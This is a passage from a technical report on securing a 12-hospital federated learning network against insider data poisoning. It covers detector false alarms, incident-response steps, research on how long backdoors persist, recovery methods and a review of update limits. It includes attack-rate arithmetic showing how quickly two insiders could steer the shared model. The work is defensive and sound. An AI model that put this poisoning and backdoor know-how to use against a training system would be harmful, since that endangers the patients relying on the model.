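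| A recomputed update that does not match | Skipped or altered training | Different software, or rounding on another processor |

An unusual update is the weakest evidence in the table, since an honest participant with rare data can also produce one. In Malkani's heart-disease data, the Swiss hospital had only 30 patients for training, and its updates were the farthest from the others. Four robust rules (counting the trimmed mean, which becomes the median in a group of four) reduced its influence to between half and two-thirds of normal. Size alone does not explain this, because on the skin images the largest centre was the outlier, and the median reduced its influence to less than half of normal.

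Uneven data can also hide attackers. According to *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), such data can make honest and malicious updates overfit in similar ways, which weakens detectors that look for overfitting.

The 12 hospitals can't check the size or direction of individual updates because they chose to hide those updates. They can still watch for failed range checks, pieces that don't match, failed audits and changes in the shared model. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, suggest that clinicians review cases on which the current model disagrees with earlier versions. Nobody has validated this method, but it doesn't require access to anyone's updates.

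### How often an alarm is right

Suppose that one hospital in 100 is hostile in a given month, and that a detector flags 80% of hostile hospitals and 5% of honest ones. If $p$ is the share of hostile hospitals, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged hospital is hostile is

$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 14\%.$$

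About six out of seven alarms would accuse an honest hospital. Tests rarely reveal this problem because researchers commonly make a fifth of the participants hostile, and with that many attackers, 80% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

A real detector may do much worse against an attacker who knows how it works. In one of Khan and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, FLDetector caught only a third of the attackers and flagged 17% of the honest participants. At those rates, if one hospital in 100 were hostile, fewer than 2% of FLDetector's alarms would be correct.

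If a second detector with the original 80% and 5% rates also flagged the hospital, the chance would rise from 14% to about 72%, provided the two detectors' mistakes were independent. But a children's hospital would probably set off any detector that measures distance from the other members. An audit that reruns the hospital's training is a better second check, because having unusual patients doesn't make a hospital fail it. The consortium should therefore audit a hospital before acting on an unusual update, but two conflicting signatures justify suspending it at once.

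### Responding to an alarm

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Each hospital copies its signed messages, connection logs and saved models to storage that the suspect cannot reach. It should do this before anyone alerts the suspect.
2. **Suspend the node.** The others leave it out from the next round. They should not recompute the current round without it, because subtracting one total from the other would reveal its update, and the hospital may be innocent.
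3. **Revoke its key** if an investigation confirms the suspicion, by the signed notice that the consortium has already agreed on.
4. **Find the models that absorbed its updates.** In a full mesh, every hospital's model contains them after one round. On a ring of 12, they reach the farthest node after six. The search should include copies outside the training network, especially any model that doctors are using.
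5. **Return to a clean checkpoint**, a saved model from before the insider's first possible crafted update, and resume training without the insider.
6. **Retest for backdoors**, and for accuracy at each hospital, before anyone uses the new model on patients.

Working out when the attack began may be the hardest part. Abtahi and colleagues estimate, from hypothetical scenarios rather than real incidents, that hospitals could take more than a year to notice poisoning in a federated system, partly because privacy rules limit audits across institutions. Keeping a year of old checkpoints takes only about 15 gigabytes, however, at 40 megabytes per checkpoint and one round a day.

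Hiding individual updates makes the investigation harder, because the total doesn't show who contributed what. The hospitals could each keep their pieces of the others' updates for a limited time and agree that a large enough group of them may reconstruct a suspect's updates after a serious alarm. This would preserve evidence, but the stored pieces could be stolen.

Testers can retest a model with known triggers and search for new ones, but a clean result does not prove that the model has no backdoor. Starting from a model that the insider never influenced is safer than trying to show that a later model is clean.

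### What remains after the insider has gone

Removing a node does not remove what its neighbours have already averaged into their models. Suppose an insider has moved every honest model by a distance of 10 in the same direction. Averaging those models leaves the displacement at 10, so only further training can reduce it. If each round of training removes 1% of the remaining displacement, about half is left after 69 rounds and a tenth after 229. A backdoor may fade even more slowly because honest data rarely correct it.

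Experiments with a central server have produced very persistent backdoors. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a backdoor that stayed effective for over 1,000 rounds in a test that removed the hostile participants after round 400, whereas older types faded gradually. In *SPA* (2025), a backdoor kept working more than 90% of the time for over 900 rounds after a 100-round attack. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) reports less extreme results, with success remaining above 50% in half of the scenarios after 600 rounds without an attacker.

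A stronger attack does not necessarily last longer. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), backdoors from continuous attacks took 53 rounds to settle below 25% success, while those from sparse, gradual attacks took 250. One sparse attack did not settle below 20% in the 919 rounds that followed. These attacks were designed to make backdoors last, so the figures show what a skilled insider could achieve rather than what is typical.

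Cleaning up a poisoned model is also unreliable. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) describes a backdoor, planted by a single hostile participant, that survived a fine-tuning defence while the model's ordinary accuracy stayed high. Other methods reconstruct a clean model from stored updates. *PDLRecover* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this for decentralised learning while protecting the stored models from leaks. But *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) warns that earlier correction methods often leave some of the malicious influence behind.

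Restarting may be better anyway. Khan and colleagues compared training from scratch with FedRecover, which estimates most of the honest updates from stored ones. After the same number of exchanges, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy and training from scratch about 80%. Identifying the attackers correctly mattered even more. When the recovery missed 30% of the attackers and excluded 30% of the honest participants, accuracy reached only 67%, compared with 82% without an attack. The hospitals should therefore finish investigating before they retrain.

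### Reviewing the 12-hospital design

The test plan reveals a weakness in the hospitals' chosen design. With the earlier limit of 0.001 per parameter, an update's norm can still reach 3.2, so two insiders can move the average by 2 × 3.2/12, or about 0.53, per round. If a backdoored model is at a distance of 10 from a clean one, the insiders could reach it in about 19 rounds, compared with 120 if updates were clipped to a norm of 0.5.

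The hospitals can fix much of this by also jointly computing the norm of each hidden update and rejecting any update whose norm exceeds 0.1, which would slow the attack to about 600 rounds. They would have to generate the privacy noise jointly and add it after the check, because the noise alone could exceed the limit.

Equal weights may also reduce accuracy somewhat. In Malkani's tests without attackers, weighting hospitals by the size of their datasets improved plain averaging by 0.6 to 5.2 points. But weighting by size gives a large hostile hospital more power. On the skin images, the weighted median copied the centre that held more than half of the data.

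| Decision | Reason | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for any two hostile hospitals | One attack can compromise several members | A supplier with access to three hospitals exceeds the plan |
| TLS 1.3 with certificates at both ends | Outsiders cannot read or change updates | Outsiders can still delay or block them |
| Vetted members with equal weights | Extra certificates or inflated data counts bring no influence | A genuine member can turn hostile, and accuracy may suffer |
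| Full mesh | No hospital has an especially dangerous position | One bad update reaches everyone in a round |
| Hidden updates and one noisy total per round | Nobody can undo a leak of patient data | The total may still reveal a little, and noise lowers accuracy |
| Limits on each parameter and on the norm | Insiders need many rounds to move the model far | Small pushes can still add up, and tight limits slow learning |
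| Verifiable secret sharing | A hospital cannot submit inconsistent pieces | A consistent update can still be harmful |
| On-site reruns of 14% of updates | A hospital that skips training has a 95% chance of discovery within 20 rounds | False patient records pass, and a single crafted update usually escapes |
| No reliance on attested hardware | Hospitals keep their own machines and could tamper with them | Other checks must catch a dishonest administrator |
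| Tests at every hospital before clinical use | Each hospital can detect harm to its own patients | Unknown triggers and very rare conditions |
| Signed logs and at least a year of checkpoints | The hospitals can go back to a model from before the attack | An older attack forces them to start again |
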